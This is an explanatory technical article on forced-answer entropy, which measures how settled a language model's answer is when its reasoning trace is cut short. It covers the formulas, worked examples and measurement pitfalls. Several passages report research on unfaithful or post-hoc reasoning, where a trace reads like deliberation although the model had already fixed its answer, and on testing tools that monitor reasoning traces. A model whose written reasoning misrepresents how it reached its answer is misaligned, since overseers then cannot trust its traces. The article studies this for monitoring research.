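# Forced-answer entropy in language models: how to estimate it and what it shows about uncertainty

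## What a forced answer is and how its entropy is defined

Forced-answer entropy measures how settled a language model's answer is at a given point in its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. To take the measurement, a researcher cuts that reasoning short, makes the model answer at once, and calculates the entropy of the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. If nearly all the probability falls on one answer, the entropy is close to zero. If the probability is spread evenly over four answers, the entropy is about 1.39 nats, the maximum for a four-option question.

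The measurement is useful because a model's written reasoning can mislead a reader. The model may write thirty sentences that appear to weigh the options when it would have given the same answer after two, and this may not be obvious from the text alone.

### Next-token probabilities and reasoning traces

A language model produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. But the next-token probabilities depend only on the preceding text, so anyone with access to them can see in one step how likely each possible next token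 is, without drawing hundreds of samples.

The probability of an answer with several tokens, such as "3% profit", is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A single-letter answer needs only one token, which is why much of the work on forced answers uses multiple-choice questions.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Users of earlier models got one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the question. Developers explicitly train reasoning models to write a trace before answering, as OpenAI explains in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. Some of these models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, put special tags around the trace, so the closing tag marks where reasoning stops and the answer begins.

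One question can serve as an example throughout. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, gave it to a small model, Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. A book that sells for 27.50 brings a 10% profit. What is the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75? The options are:

- A: 2% profit
- B: 3% profit
- C: 2% loss
- D: 3% loss

The book cost 27.50 / 1.10 = 25.00, so a price of 25.75 gives a 3% profit and the correct answer is B. The model calculates the cost price correctly in its trace, but then writes "Now, we can calculate the loss as follows" and ends on D. Zur and colleagues had the model continue many times from each point in the trace and found that the word "loss" shifted its final answers sharply from B towards D.

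### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

We could instead leave the trace alone and measure the model's uncertainty about each next token as it writes, but much of this uncertainty concerns wording. After the cost price, the model could go on with "Now", "So" or "Next", and all three might lead to the same calculation. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives a constructed example that compares two positions in a trace. At the first, the choice of connecting word is open but the content that follows is practically decided. At the second, in the middle of a calculation, the content is open. Ordinary next-token entropy is higher at the first position, even though the uncertainty about content there is sixteen times smaller.

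Forcing avoids this by making the answer the next token. The researcher takes the prefix (the part of the trace up to the cut) and adds a forcing suffix such as "So, the answer is:", along with the closing tag if the model uses reasoning tags. The model must then answer without further reasoning, and its next-token probabilities for A, B, C and D show which answer it favours at that point and by how much. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) lets the model generate exactly one token after the cut and records the probability of each letter. *STEP* (2026) does much the same with the suffix "Final Answer:".

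The four probabilities make up the forced-answer distribution. They may add up to less than one because some probability (the outside mass) can fall on tokens that are not permitted answers, so researchers often rescale the four to add up to one. Forcing does not change the original trace, since the researcher works on a copy of the prefix. The researcher can therefore force an answer after each sentence of the same trace.

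Suppose we cut the trace about the book in three places and get the following probabilities, which are made up for illustration. With no reasoning, the model gives each of the four options 0.25. When the cut comes after the cost price of 25.00, the model gives the 2% options 0 and gives a 3% profit and a 3% loss 0.5 each. When the cut comes after the sentence about calculating the loss, it gives D 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each.

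### Shannon entropy

Shannon entropy turns each of these distributions into one number. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the definition is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the options. The quantity −ln p is a measure of how surprising an outcome is. It is 0 for an outcome that is certain, 0.69 for one with probability 0.5 and 4.61 for one with probability 0.01. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability. An option with probability zero adds nothing to the sum.

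Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *HARP* (2024), a paper on hesitation in language models, describes entropy as the expected number of bits needed to resolve the uncertainty of a prediction.

For the even spread over four options, every outcome has the same surprise, ln 4, so the average is also ln 4, or 1.39 nats. For the two-way split, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the third distribution, the favoured option contributes 0.97 × 0.030 = 0.03 nats and each of the other three contributes 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.046, for a total of 0.17. Most of that total comes from the three unlikely options, so entropy is sensitive to small probabilities when the model is close to certain.

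| Point of the cut | A | B | C | D | Entropy H (nats) | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
| After the cost price | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| After "calculate the loss" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.18 |

The last column is often easier to read than the entropy itself. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of options still in play: four for the even spread, two for the split, and barely more than one for the last distribution. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, use exp(H) in this way, as the effective number of plausible answers at each point in a trace. (Their distributions come from letting the model finish its reasoning many times, but the formula is the same.)

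Entropy depends on the whole distribution, so it can disagree with the probability of the most likely answer. If one option has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the effective number is about 2.6. By this measure the model is more uncertain than in the even two-way split, even though its most likely answer has a probability of 0.7 rather than 0.5. The more useful measure depends on whether the researcher cares about how many answers compete or how probable the top one is.

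The entropy also does not show which answer is most probable. A model that puts 0.97 on B has the same entropy, 0.17, as a model that puts 0.97 on D, but only B is right in the book question. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove more generally that a full sequence of entropies along a trace does not determine the sequence of distributions behind it. In one of their traces, the answer 12 dominates at first and then gives way to 18. The entropy might rise and fall again during such a switch, but it could not identify the two answers. It is therefore worth keeping the four probabilities along with the entropy.

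The maximum entropy for a question with K options is ln K, so entropy can reach 2.30 nats on a ten-option question, such as those in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. An entropy of 0.69 nats is half the maximum for a four-option question and less than a third of it for a ten-option one, though it means two effective options in both cases.

### Where the measurement came from

Researchers were cutting reasoning traces short before they computed any entropy from the results. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer or was post-hoc, meaning written when the conclusion was already fixed. They collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, using a model with 175 billion parameters. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. The researchers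 cut each trace after every sentence, beginning with an empty trace, and asked for the single most likely answer each time. Then they counted how often this matched the answer from the complete trace.

The results of this early-answering test varied widely. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, the set of algebra problems that includes the book question, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and early answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between how much the answer depended on the trace and how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second to AQuA in how much the answer depended on the trace, but reasoning improved accuracy on it by only one percentage point.

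Lanham and colleagues collected the next-token probabilities of the answer choices, so they could have computed the entropy. They instead reported the rate of matching, which is a coarser measure. If the probability of an answer fell from 0.97 to 0.51 during a trace, the answer would still count as a match, but the entropy would rise.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, later examined a simpler measure from that earlier paper, the rate at which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. They tested three other families of models and found that weaker models often gave the same answer both times because they favoured a particular letter, whatever option it stood for. After they corrected for this, the measure closely followed the models' accuracy (R² = 0.74), so they doubted that it measured faithfulness at all.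 Forced answers call for the same caution, because a model that puts 0.97 on D before any reasoning may be able to solve the problem without a trace, or it may have a preference for the letter D.

Others have used truncation in different ways. *LIFT* (2025) measured the drop in the answer's log-probability when part of the trace is missing, instead of counting matching answers. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, used entropy just after the closing tag as a signal that a model could stop reasoning early. Ballon and colleagues built on Lanham and colleagues' test by cutting the much longer traces of recent reasoning models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, their five models got between 31% and 42% right with no reasoning and between 49% and 73% right with the full trace, so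 the models' answers to questions this hard are often still unsettled when the trace begins.

The term "forced answer entropy" appeared in 2026 in *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, an abstract at the machine-learning conference ICLR that lists estimating it among five tasks for testing tools that monitor reasoning traces. In an Alignment Forum post the same year, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe the task in detail as part of a set of nine. They force an answer from the model Qwen3-32B at every sentence boundary and compute the entropy in nats, and the task is to predict that number from the partial trace alone. Other papers use different names for closely related quantities. For instance, Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, samples a handful of answers at each step and refers to the entropy of the answer distribution.

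Ivanova and colleagues credit the technique to Zur and colleagues, who used a different procedure. Zur and colleagues let the model continue to the end from each point and used the phrase "Therefore, the answer is:" only to extract the final answer. They took this approach from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), by Bigelow and colleagues, and it can require millions of tokens for a single trace. A forced answer to a multiple-choice question takes only one token per cut, but it measures the model's answer at the moment of interruption, which may differ from the one the model would reach if it continued.

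### The question the measurement is meant to answer

Ivanova and colleagues introduce the task by asking whether a model halfway through its reasoning has "already made up its mind". In terms of the measurement, this figure of speech means that nearly all the forced-answer probability is on one option. A further question is whether someone reading the trace could tell.

Two of their examples differ in how well the trace shows when the model settled on its answer. In the first, Qwen3-32B has to find the one false statement among four about the virus that causes COVID-19. In its trace, the model goes through statements A, B, C and D in order, comments on each and concludes that B is false. The forced-answer entropy shows that the model was certain of its answer from the first sentence, even though the trace reads like an examination of the options. The second example is a puzzle about the order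 of five books on a shelf. The entropy goes up and down for some time and falls permanently only once the model has worked out the arrangement, so a reader can tell roughly from the text when the answer was settled.

In the virus example, the model may have settled on its answer in the first sentence and spent the rest of the trace checking it, or it may have been making up reasons for it. We would expect low entropy in both cases. Lanham and colleagues also warn that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning which does affect the answer can be unfaithful.

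## What the number measures: the answer now and the answer the model would reach

A forced answer may differ from the one the model would reach if it continued, so forced-answer entropy is not a forecast of the final answer.

Let q be the forced-answer distribution at some prefix, and let p be the eventual-answer distribution, which gives the probability of each final answer if the model continues freely from the same prefix. Researchers can estimate p by sampling many continuations and counting the final answers, after grouping any free-text answers by meaning. If 35 of 50 continuations end on B, the estimate of p(B) is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.06.

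Work on answer entropy uses both distributions. Ivanova and colleagues force the answer, so they measure the entropy of q. For several of their other tasks, they use free continuations as the ground truth, because a single continuation shows only one way a trace could go. To decide whether a model is about to stop reasoning, for example, they run 50 continuations and keep a case only if at least 45 agree. Zhao runs five continuations from each step with no forcing phrase, which gives an estimate of the entropy of p. But Zhao stops each continuation at 150 tokens and discards it if it contains no answer by then, so the estimate leaves out the continuations that take longest to reach an answer.

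### Two invented cases

Suppose the question is to add 38, 47, 56 and 29, and the options are 160, 170, 180 and 190. The trace so far reads "38 + 47 = 85". If the model cannot do the remaining additions in one step, q may be uniform over the four options, with an entropy of 1.39 nats. But if the model reliably adds two numbers at a time, every continuation ends at 170, and the entropy of p is 0.

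Suppose the model is partway through another question and has reached a figure that matches option A, but has failed to account for one of the question's conditions. If we force an answer here, the model gives A a probability of 0.97. If we let it continue, it answers A half the time, and the other half it rereads the question, accounts for the condition and answers C.

| Case | q (forced now) | Entropy of q (nats) | p (left to finish) | Entropy of p (nats) |
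|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-finished sum | 0.25 on each option | 1.39 | 1 on B | 0 |
| Overlooked condition | 0.97 on A, 0.01 on each other option | 0.17 | 0.5 on A, 0.5 on C | 0.69 |

A developer who stops the model early to save tokens gets an answer drawn from q, so stopping the sum at this point would be a mistake even though its outcome is certain. Someone who wants to know whether the remaining reasoning could still change the outcome needs p. The phrase "made up its mind" could refer to either distribution.

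### How the eventual-answer distribution changes from step to step

The distribution p obeys a simple law. Let x be the prefix and let π(w) be the probability that the model writes w as its next token. Write p_x for the eventual-answer distribution at x, and p_xw for the same distribution once the model has added w. Every way of finishing from x begins with some next token, so for any answer a,

p_x(a) = Σ π(w) p_xw(a)

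where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Today's p is the average of the next step's p, weighted by how likely the model is to take each step. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* builds its estimate in exactly this way: it samples continuations separately for each likely next token and then weights the results by the token probabilities. The equation holds equally well if each step is a sentence.

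The law has a consequence for entropy. If we mix several distributions together, the mixture is at least as spread out as its parts are on average. Since p_x is a mixture of the distributions p_xw,

H(p_x) ≥ Σ π(w) H(p_xw)

The expected entropy of p can therefore stay level or fall from one step to the next, but it cannot rise. The size of the expected fall is

H(p_x) − Σ π(w) H(p_xw) = Σ π(w) KL(p_xw ‖ p_x)

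where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. This quantity is the mutual information between the next step and the final answer, or how much we learn about the answer, on average, by seeing what the model writes next. It is zero only if none of the possible next steps would change the chances of any answer.

For example, suppose p assigns probability 0.9 to B and 0.1 to D, so its entropy is 0.33 nats. With probability 0.8, the model's next sentence confirms its calculation, and B becomes certain. With probability 0.2, the next sentence casts doubt on the calculation, and B and D become equally likely. The average probability of B is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as the law requires. The average entropy is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 nats, so the next sentence carries 0.19 nats of information about the answer. In one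 trace out of five, though, the entropy of p rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, which is consistent with the law because it only concerns the average.

The average also has to be over the model's own continuations, sampled at the same settings that define p. The law need not hold along a trace where the model always took the most probable token, or among traces selected for ending in a wrong answer. It can also seem to fail when finished traces drop out of the average, because a finished trace has an entropy of zero and those still running are likely to be less settled.

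### Why forced answers obey no such law

We get q at the prefix x by adding the forcing suffix to x, and q one token later by adding the suffix to x plus the next token w. Neither of these texts is a continuation of the other, so the rules of probability do not relate q at x to q at x plus w. They do relate the corresponding values of p, because every continuation of x is a continuation of x plus some next token w.

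Suppose that a question resembles a familiar puzzle whose answer is A, and the model assigns A a probability of 0.97 before any reasoning. The first sentence of every trace then includes a detail that rules out the familiar solution, and forcing an answer after that sentence gives an even split between A and C. The forced-answer entropy rises from 0.17 to 0.69 nats on every continuation, so its average rises too, whereas the average entropy of p cannot rise.

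Forced-answer entropy can therefore rise without any measurement error. Ivanova and colleagues note that it may fall, jump back up when the model reconsiders, and then fall again. In their main set of questions, the correlation between prefix length and forced-answer entropy was only −0.09. This figure pools many questions, and the longest prefixes probably come from the hardest ones, so it does not show how entropy changes within a typical trace. If the average forced-answer entropy rises over many freely sampled continuations, q must differ from p at one or both of the two steps, because the average could not rise if they were equal at both.

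### How far the two differ in real models

An early experiment on Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, which had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning, found a pattern similar to the half-finished sum. The researcher gave the models arithmetic questions with three options, cut each trace after every sentence, and measured p using ten continuations and q using the words "The answer is". When the original trace was right, nearly all continuations from any point were also right, except with the smallest model. Yet the forced answers were barely better 60–80% of the way through the trace than at the start, and they became confident only at the very end, when the trace usually stated the result. When the original trace was wrong, the larger models often recovered if they continued from an early sentence, but seldom from a late one.

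Ballon and colleagues made a similar comparison with recent reasoning models, but they took partial traces from which one model had given a wrong answer and gave them to another, generally stronger model. The second model either had to answer at once or could finish reasoning first. The ranges below cover different pairs of models on GPQA Diamond.

| Share of the trace handed over | Right if forced at once | Right after continuing | Same wrong answer if forced at once | Same wrong answer after continuing |
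|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21–34% | 43–68% | 28–51% | 15–33% |
| 80% | 16–25% | 26–50% | 50–66% | 30–57% |

Both conditions use the same prefix and model, so the gap is a difference between q and p. It is probably larger here than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prefixes that had already led a model into error. Still, a forced answer can follow a mistake in the text that the model would have corrected with more room to write.

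At the start of a trace, the two distributions often have the same most likely answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested EF-32B, a forecasting model, with an empty reasoning block that makes it answer immediately. On 67% of test questions, the forced answer matched the one the model most often reached by reasoning, but the figure was only 56% in the set for the first quarter of 2026. On two-thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading answer.

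Each finished trace tends to settle on one answer, so the distribution after any one trace is narrow, even if different traces settle on different answers. This sharpening therefore does not show that p was narrower than q at the start. To find out how uncertain the outcome was then, we have to pool the answers from many traces.

### Steering and predicting the eventual answer

In an ICML 2025 workshop poster, Zur and colleagues used full continuations, so their results are about p. They asked whether a model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token, contain information about the answers it might still reach.

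In one experiment, they tried to steer Llama-3.2 3B Instruct towards a chosen answer. They collected 500 traces that ended at that answer and 500 that did not, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. They added the resulting vector to the model's activations from a given token onwards and generated ten continuations. They measured success as the share that reached the chosen answer, minus the share that would have done so without steering. In the question about the book, steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, had some success until the model wrote the word "loss", after which success dropped almost to zero. Across the tokens of this trace, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of a 3% profit under p, both on logarithmic scales.

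Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best when the model is uncertain about its final answer. This is plausible, but the experiment covers only four questions because estimating p takes so much compute. The correlation is also with the probability of one answer, not with entropy. In the book question, the correct answer becomes improbable at the same word where the outcome becomes settled, so we cannot tell whether steering fails because the model is no longer uncertain or because that answer has become improbable. A better test would use a point where the chosen answer is improbable but the model could still reach several others.

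Their other experiment used activations to predict p without running any continuations. They trained a linear probe on ten questions from AQuA and measured its error by KL divergence on held-out tokens. The error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer and 1.53 for predicting an even spread. A probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, reading the same text had an error of 0.19, so most of the information was available from the text. Zur and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap reflects information in Llama's activations that is not in the text, but Gemma is also a smaller model and may be worse at the mathematics. The held-out tokens also came from the same ten traces as the training tokens, so the probe had been trained on neighbouring positions where p was probably similar.

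### Whether a forced answer shows a belief

Even someone who only cares about the model's present state might doubt that q captures it. A reasoning model learns to finish its trace before it answers, so it would hardly ever write a trace that breaks off in the middle of a calculation and continues with "So, the answer is:" (researchers call such text off-policy). The model still assigns probabilities to the next token, but the result may be a guess that the suffix provokes and that played no role in the reasoning up to that point.

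Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a possible sign of this. They predicted models' final answers on MMLU questions from partial traces, both by forcing and with a probe that reads the activations of the whole prefix. Forcing did worse relative to the probe on smaller models, and they suggest that the off-policy prompt may be one reason. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned to predict p, since they trained it to predict the final answer. In a case like the half-finished sum, we would expect such a probe to beat forcing even if forcing worked perfectly.

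One reply is that some uses of q do not require the model to hold a belief. If a developer plans to interrupt the model and use its answer, the distribution under interruption is what matters. But this reply does not support the claim that a trace is a show of reasoning towards a conclusion the model already held, because that claim is about what the model believed.

Some evidence suggests that forced answers are more than a reaction to the suffix. Ballon and colleagues replaced each prefix with other text of the same length before forcing an answer. Compared with no reasoning, the full original trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random tokens changed it by between −4 and +4 points, a trace from a different question changed it by between −18 and +3, and the original tokens in shuffled order raised it by up to 11. The forced answer therefore depends mainly on the information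 about the question in the prefix. Boppana and colleagues found that, for two large models, forced answers and probes both predicted the final answer to MMLU questions with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace. The probe involves no suffix, so forcing does not easily explain their agreement on these questions.

However, a model forced to answer might infer an answer from the partial trace, as any reader could, without having used that answer while writing the trace. A researcher could test this by changing the activations at the cut so that q moves from A to C, then checking whether free continuations also move towards C. If they do, the model's reasoning draws on whatever the forced answer reveals; otherwise, the forced answer is a side effect.

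Researchers could also train a copy of the model to answer when interrupted at random points, then compare its forced answers with the original's at the same prefixes. If the answers changed little, that would suggest that unfamiliarity with being interrupted was not distorting q. A large change would be harder to interpret, because the training might also have taught the model to solve the questions faster.

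### Entropy of the wording along the trace

Some researchers average the entropy of every next token along the trace, which mostly measures uncertainty about wording. This average is loosely connected to p, because on average a token cannot reduce the entropy of p by more than the token's own entropy. A token that was almost certain in advance can therefore reduce it very little, but a high-entropy token may not reduce it at all. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* looks at the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and estimates how many are in that group because the model could choose among several connecting words. The share was at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 26–41% in models with mathematical pretraining or training on the output of a reasoning model. One model's average may therefore be higher than another's because of its style.

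The two kinds of entropy can also differ in how well they predict errors. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) asked models whether an object was in a picture and measured how well each entropy identified the wrong "yes" answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the entropy of the answer after the full trace did no better than chance (AUROC 0.492), while the entropy along the trace reached 0.647. The gap was smaller for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, with 0.716 for the answer and 0.759 for the trace.

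Entropy over the whole vocabulary differs from entropy over the answers, even at a single position. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) measured whole-vocabulary entropy just before a model's first word and found that an instruction to think step by step lowered it in Mistral-7B but raised it in Llama-3.1-8B. That first word begins an explanation, so neither change is much evidence about the answer. Vera warns that the measure is sensitive to small details at the end of the prompt and suggests restricting the distribution to the option letters for multiple-choice questions, as forced-answer entropy does.

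## Forcing the answer and reading the probabilities

When each permitted answer is a single letter, the token probabilities at one position in the text give the whole forced-answer distribution. Its entropy depends on how the researcher builds the text before that position and on which tokens count as answers. The steps below follow the procedure Ivanova and colleagues used with Qwen3-32B.

1. Sample a reasoning trace. Ivanova and colleagues drew ten per question at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and values below 1 favour the likelier tokens).
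2. Split the trace into sentences at full stops, question marks, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks.
3. For each sentence boundary, rebuild the prefix: the question, the opening tag and all the reasoning up to that boundary.
4. Add the forcing suffix, "So, the answer is:".
5. Close the thinking block with the model's closing tag.
6. Read the log-probabilities of the option letters at the next position.
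7. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
8. Compute the entropy.

If ℓᵢ is the log-probability of letter i, its rescaled probability is

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the option letters. Step 8 applies the entropy formula to these values.

For example, log-probabilities of −0.22, −1.90, −4.60 and −5.30 give probabilities of 0.803, 0.150, 0.010 and 0.005. These sum to 0.967, so the outside mass is 0.033. After rescaling, the entropy is 0.52 nats. Some software returns logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probabilities. The same formula works for logits because they differ from log-probabilities by a constant that cancels during rescaling.

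Each boundary requires processing the prefix and generating one token, but software can reuse much of the prefix computation from one boundary to the next. Ivanova and colleagues kept at most 30 readings per trace so that long traces wouldn't dominate the dataset. Their training set has 12,247 readings from 43 questions, an average of about 28 per trace, so most traces must have come close to that limit.

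### Cutting and rebuilding the trace

A simple sentence splitter sometimes cuts text where no sentence ends. In the question about the book, it could split 27.50 at the decimal point. In the puzzle about five books on a shelf, it could end a prefix at the "1." of a numbered list. The model would then have to answer in the middle of a number or straight after a list marker. Requiring a space after the full stop fixes the first case but not the second, so it helps to read a sample of prefixes before computing anything.

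Boppana and colleagues cut only at the blank lines between paragraphs, which avoids most of these problems but makes the timing coarser. If the model settles on an answer halfway through a long paragraph, the entropy appears to fall only at the end of that paragraph.

The prefix should copy the model's own text exactly, including spaces and line breaks, because different whitespace gives different tokens. It is also easy to include the opening tag twice. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that Qwen3's chat template, the code that puts a conversation into the format the model expects, adds an opening tag to the prompt by default. If the researcher then pastes in a trace that starts with its own opening tag, the prompt is malformed.

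### Where to put the suffix

The suffix can go inside the thinking block or after it, and researchers have tried several arrangements.

| Text added after the prefix | What would naturally come next | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| "So, the answer is:", then the closing tag | The start of the reply, perhaps a line break | Ivanova and colleagues |
| The closing tag, then a JSON answer up to the opening quotation mark | A letter | Boppana and colleagues |
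| "Final Answer" and the command for an answer box, with the thinking block still open | An opening brace, then a letter | Koh and colleagues, for trial answers on GPQA |
| The closing tag alone | Any word that could open a reply | Wang and colleagues |

The first arrangement may read the probabilities too early. According to Koh and colleagues, Qwen3 normally ends its reasoning with a line break, the closing tag and two more line breaks before starting its reply. Ivanova and colleagues describe reading the probabilities straight after the tag, where a line break may take most of the probability and leave little for the letters. A researcher can check this by looking at the most probable tokens at that position. If line breaks dominate, the researcher can add them to the text and read the next position instead.

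Boppana and colleagues' original question asked for an answer in JSON, a standard data format. They chose a JSON opening as their suffix because it gave the highest rate of immediate letter answers. This is a good way to keep the probability of non-letter answers low, but two suffixes could both produce a letter every time and still give different entropies.

Wang and colleagues compute the entropy of the first token after the closing tag over the whole vocabulary, without using option letters. Their rule ends the reasoning once a running estimate of the entropy's variance drops below a threshold, so it depends less on how high the entropy is than on whether it has stopped changing. They found that accuracy had levelled off by the time the entropy stabilised. However, as with Vera's whole-vocabulary measure, this entropy partly reflects how the reply opens, so it is not comparable with an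 entropy over four letters.

### How much the wording of the suffix matters

If the entropy depended heavily on the exact phrase, it would reflect the phrase more than the model's answer. Ivanova and colleagues compared "So, the answer is:" with four other wordings, such as "My final answer is:" and "Based on my analysis, I choose:", on five GPQA Diamond questions with 20 sentence boundaries each. Five wordings make ten pairs, so the five questions gave 50 comparisons. For each comparison, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two wordings agree when ranking the boundaries by entropy. The mean was 0.62 and the median 0.67, and they concluded that the entropy trajectory is "broadly robust to anchor wording".

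A correlation of 0.62 is well above zero, so the rises and falls along a trace are not just a product of one wording. But the wordings still disagree a lot. If the entropies had a roughly normal joint distribution, two wordings with this correlation would agree about which of two boundaries had the higher entropy about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated readings. The mean is lower than the median, which suggests that some comparisons had much lower correlations than the typical one.

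Some of that disagreement may be harmless. When the entropy is close to zero throughout a trace, the ranks depend on tiny differences, so two wordings can produce different rankings even when both show that the model is nearly certain. Publishing the differences in nats would show how often this happened.

However, rank correlation ignores the level of the entropy. One wording could give values twice as high as another at every boundary and the correlation would still be 1. This matters because Ivanova and colleagues' task is to predict the entropy in nats. The test also covers only one model and five hard questions. All five phrases are close paraphrases, so the test cannot show whether a JSON suffix after the closing tag would give the same trajectory.

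The evidence therefore supports comparing broad stretches of a trace, such as high entropy early and low entropy late, but not relying on a single reading or saying that the entropy crossed a threshold at sentence 14 rather than sentence 17. For claims like these, researchers should repeat the measurement with several suffixes on at least some traces, then report the typical difference between suffixes in nats and how often the favoured option changes.

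Averaging the probabilities across suffixes can give a much higher entropy than any single suffix does. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.97 under one suffix and D a probability of 0.97 under another, with 0.01 on each of the other three options. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.17 nats, but their average has an entropy of 0.79 nats. The lower value measures the model's uncertainty under either suffix, while the higher value also includes the disagreement between suffixes. Reporting both would show how much that disagreement adds.

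### Which tokens count as an answer

In many tokenizers (the software that divides text into tokens), "B" and " B" with a leading space are different tokens. After a colon, the model usually writes the version with the space, but after a line break or a quotation mark it usually writes the one without. A program that looks up the wrong version reads the probabilities of two unlikely tokens and rescales them into a plausible-looking distribution.

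For example, suppose the model gives " B" a probability of 0.800 and " D" 0.150, while "B" without the space gets 0.004 and "D" gets 0.006. Someone who reads only the versions without a space would conclude that D leads by 0.6 to 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67 nats. Adding the versions gives B 0.804 and D 0.156. After rescaling, B leads by 0.84 to 0.16 and the entropy is 0.44 nats. The probabilities for each letter have to be added before taking logarithms.

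Punctuation before the answer can shift it by one token. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, gave older, non-reasoning models worked examples that ended in the form "So the answer is (e)". A model that follows this pattern will put most of its probability on the opening bracket, so a researcher should include the bracket in the suffix and read the probabilities for the next token. Yang and colleagues used some datasets with a fixed set of answers, such as a to e or yes and no, to check whether the probability fell on legitimate choices.

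The letter A causes a further problem because it is also a word. If the model is about to start its reply with "A loss of 3%", the probability of the first token counts towards option A, although that reply means option D in the book question. A suffix that ends in an opening bracket or quotation mark makes this much less likely.

#### Missing options

The list must include every permitted answer. Ivanova and colleagues name A, B, C and D as the answer tokens, but their puzzle about the five books has options A to E, and they do not describe how they treated E. Anyone who reuses the data should check the released code. Leaving out an option can raise or lower the entropy, as these invented distributions show.

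| Probabilities for A, B, C, D, E | Entropy with all five (nats) | Entropy without E (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.96 | 0.22 | 1.39 |

In the first row, the model's probability is split between A and E, but leaving out E makes the model look nearly certain of A. In the second, nearly all the probability is on E, but leaving out E makes the model look completely undecided. The correct answer to the bookshelf puzzle is A, so the final fall in entropy would probably still appear if E were left out. Some of the earlier rises and falls could be probability moving to and from E.

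#### Interfaces that return only the top tokens

Software often returns only the most probable tokens at each position. Boppana and colleagues collected a letter's score only if the letter was among the top 20, and Ivanova and colleagues requested the top 50 for a related task. A letter missing from the list still has some probability, but no more than the last token on the list, so we can put limits on the entropy.

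Suppose A has probability 0.90, B has 0.06, and C and D are missing from the list of the top 20 tokens, the last of which has 0.0004. The entropy is 0.234 nats if C and D have zero probability and 0.241 if each has the maximum possible, 0.0004, so the difference is negligible. Now suppose A has 0.02, the other three letters are missing, and the 20th token has 0.005. The entropy could then be anywhere from 0 to 1.15 nats. Setting the missing letters to zero would give an entropy of 0, which implies complete certainty, even though A has a probability of only 0.02.

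The entropy also depends on whether the software reports probabilities before or after it applies the sampling temperature. A split of 0.70 to 0.30 has an entropy of 0.61 nats. At a temperature of 0.6, the same split becomes 0.80 to 0.20, with an entropy of 0.49 nats. Either version can be legitimate, but a study should use the same one throughout. The adjusted version better matches the answers the model would produce at that setting.

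### When most of the probability falls outside the options

Rescaling always produces a distribution that adds up to one, even if the model was unlikely to give any of the permitted answers. Consider this reading:

| Next token | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.57 | Left out |

The rescaled distribution has an entropy of 0.82 nats, which suggests that the model leans towards A with some doubt. This figure leaves out the 57% probability that the model would start with something other than an option letter.

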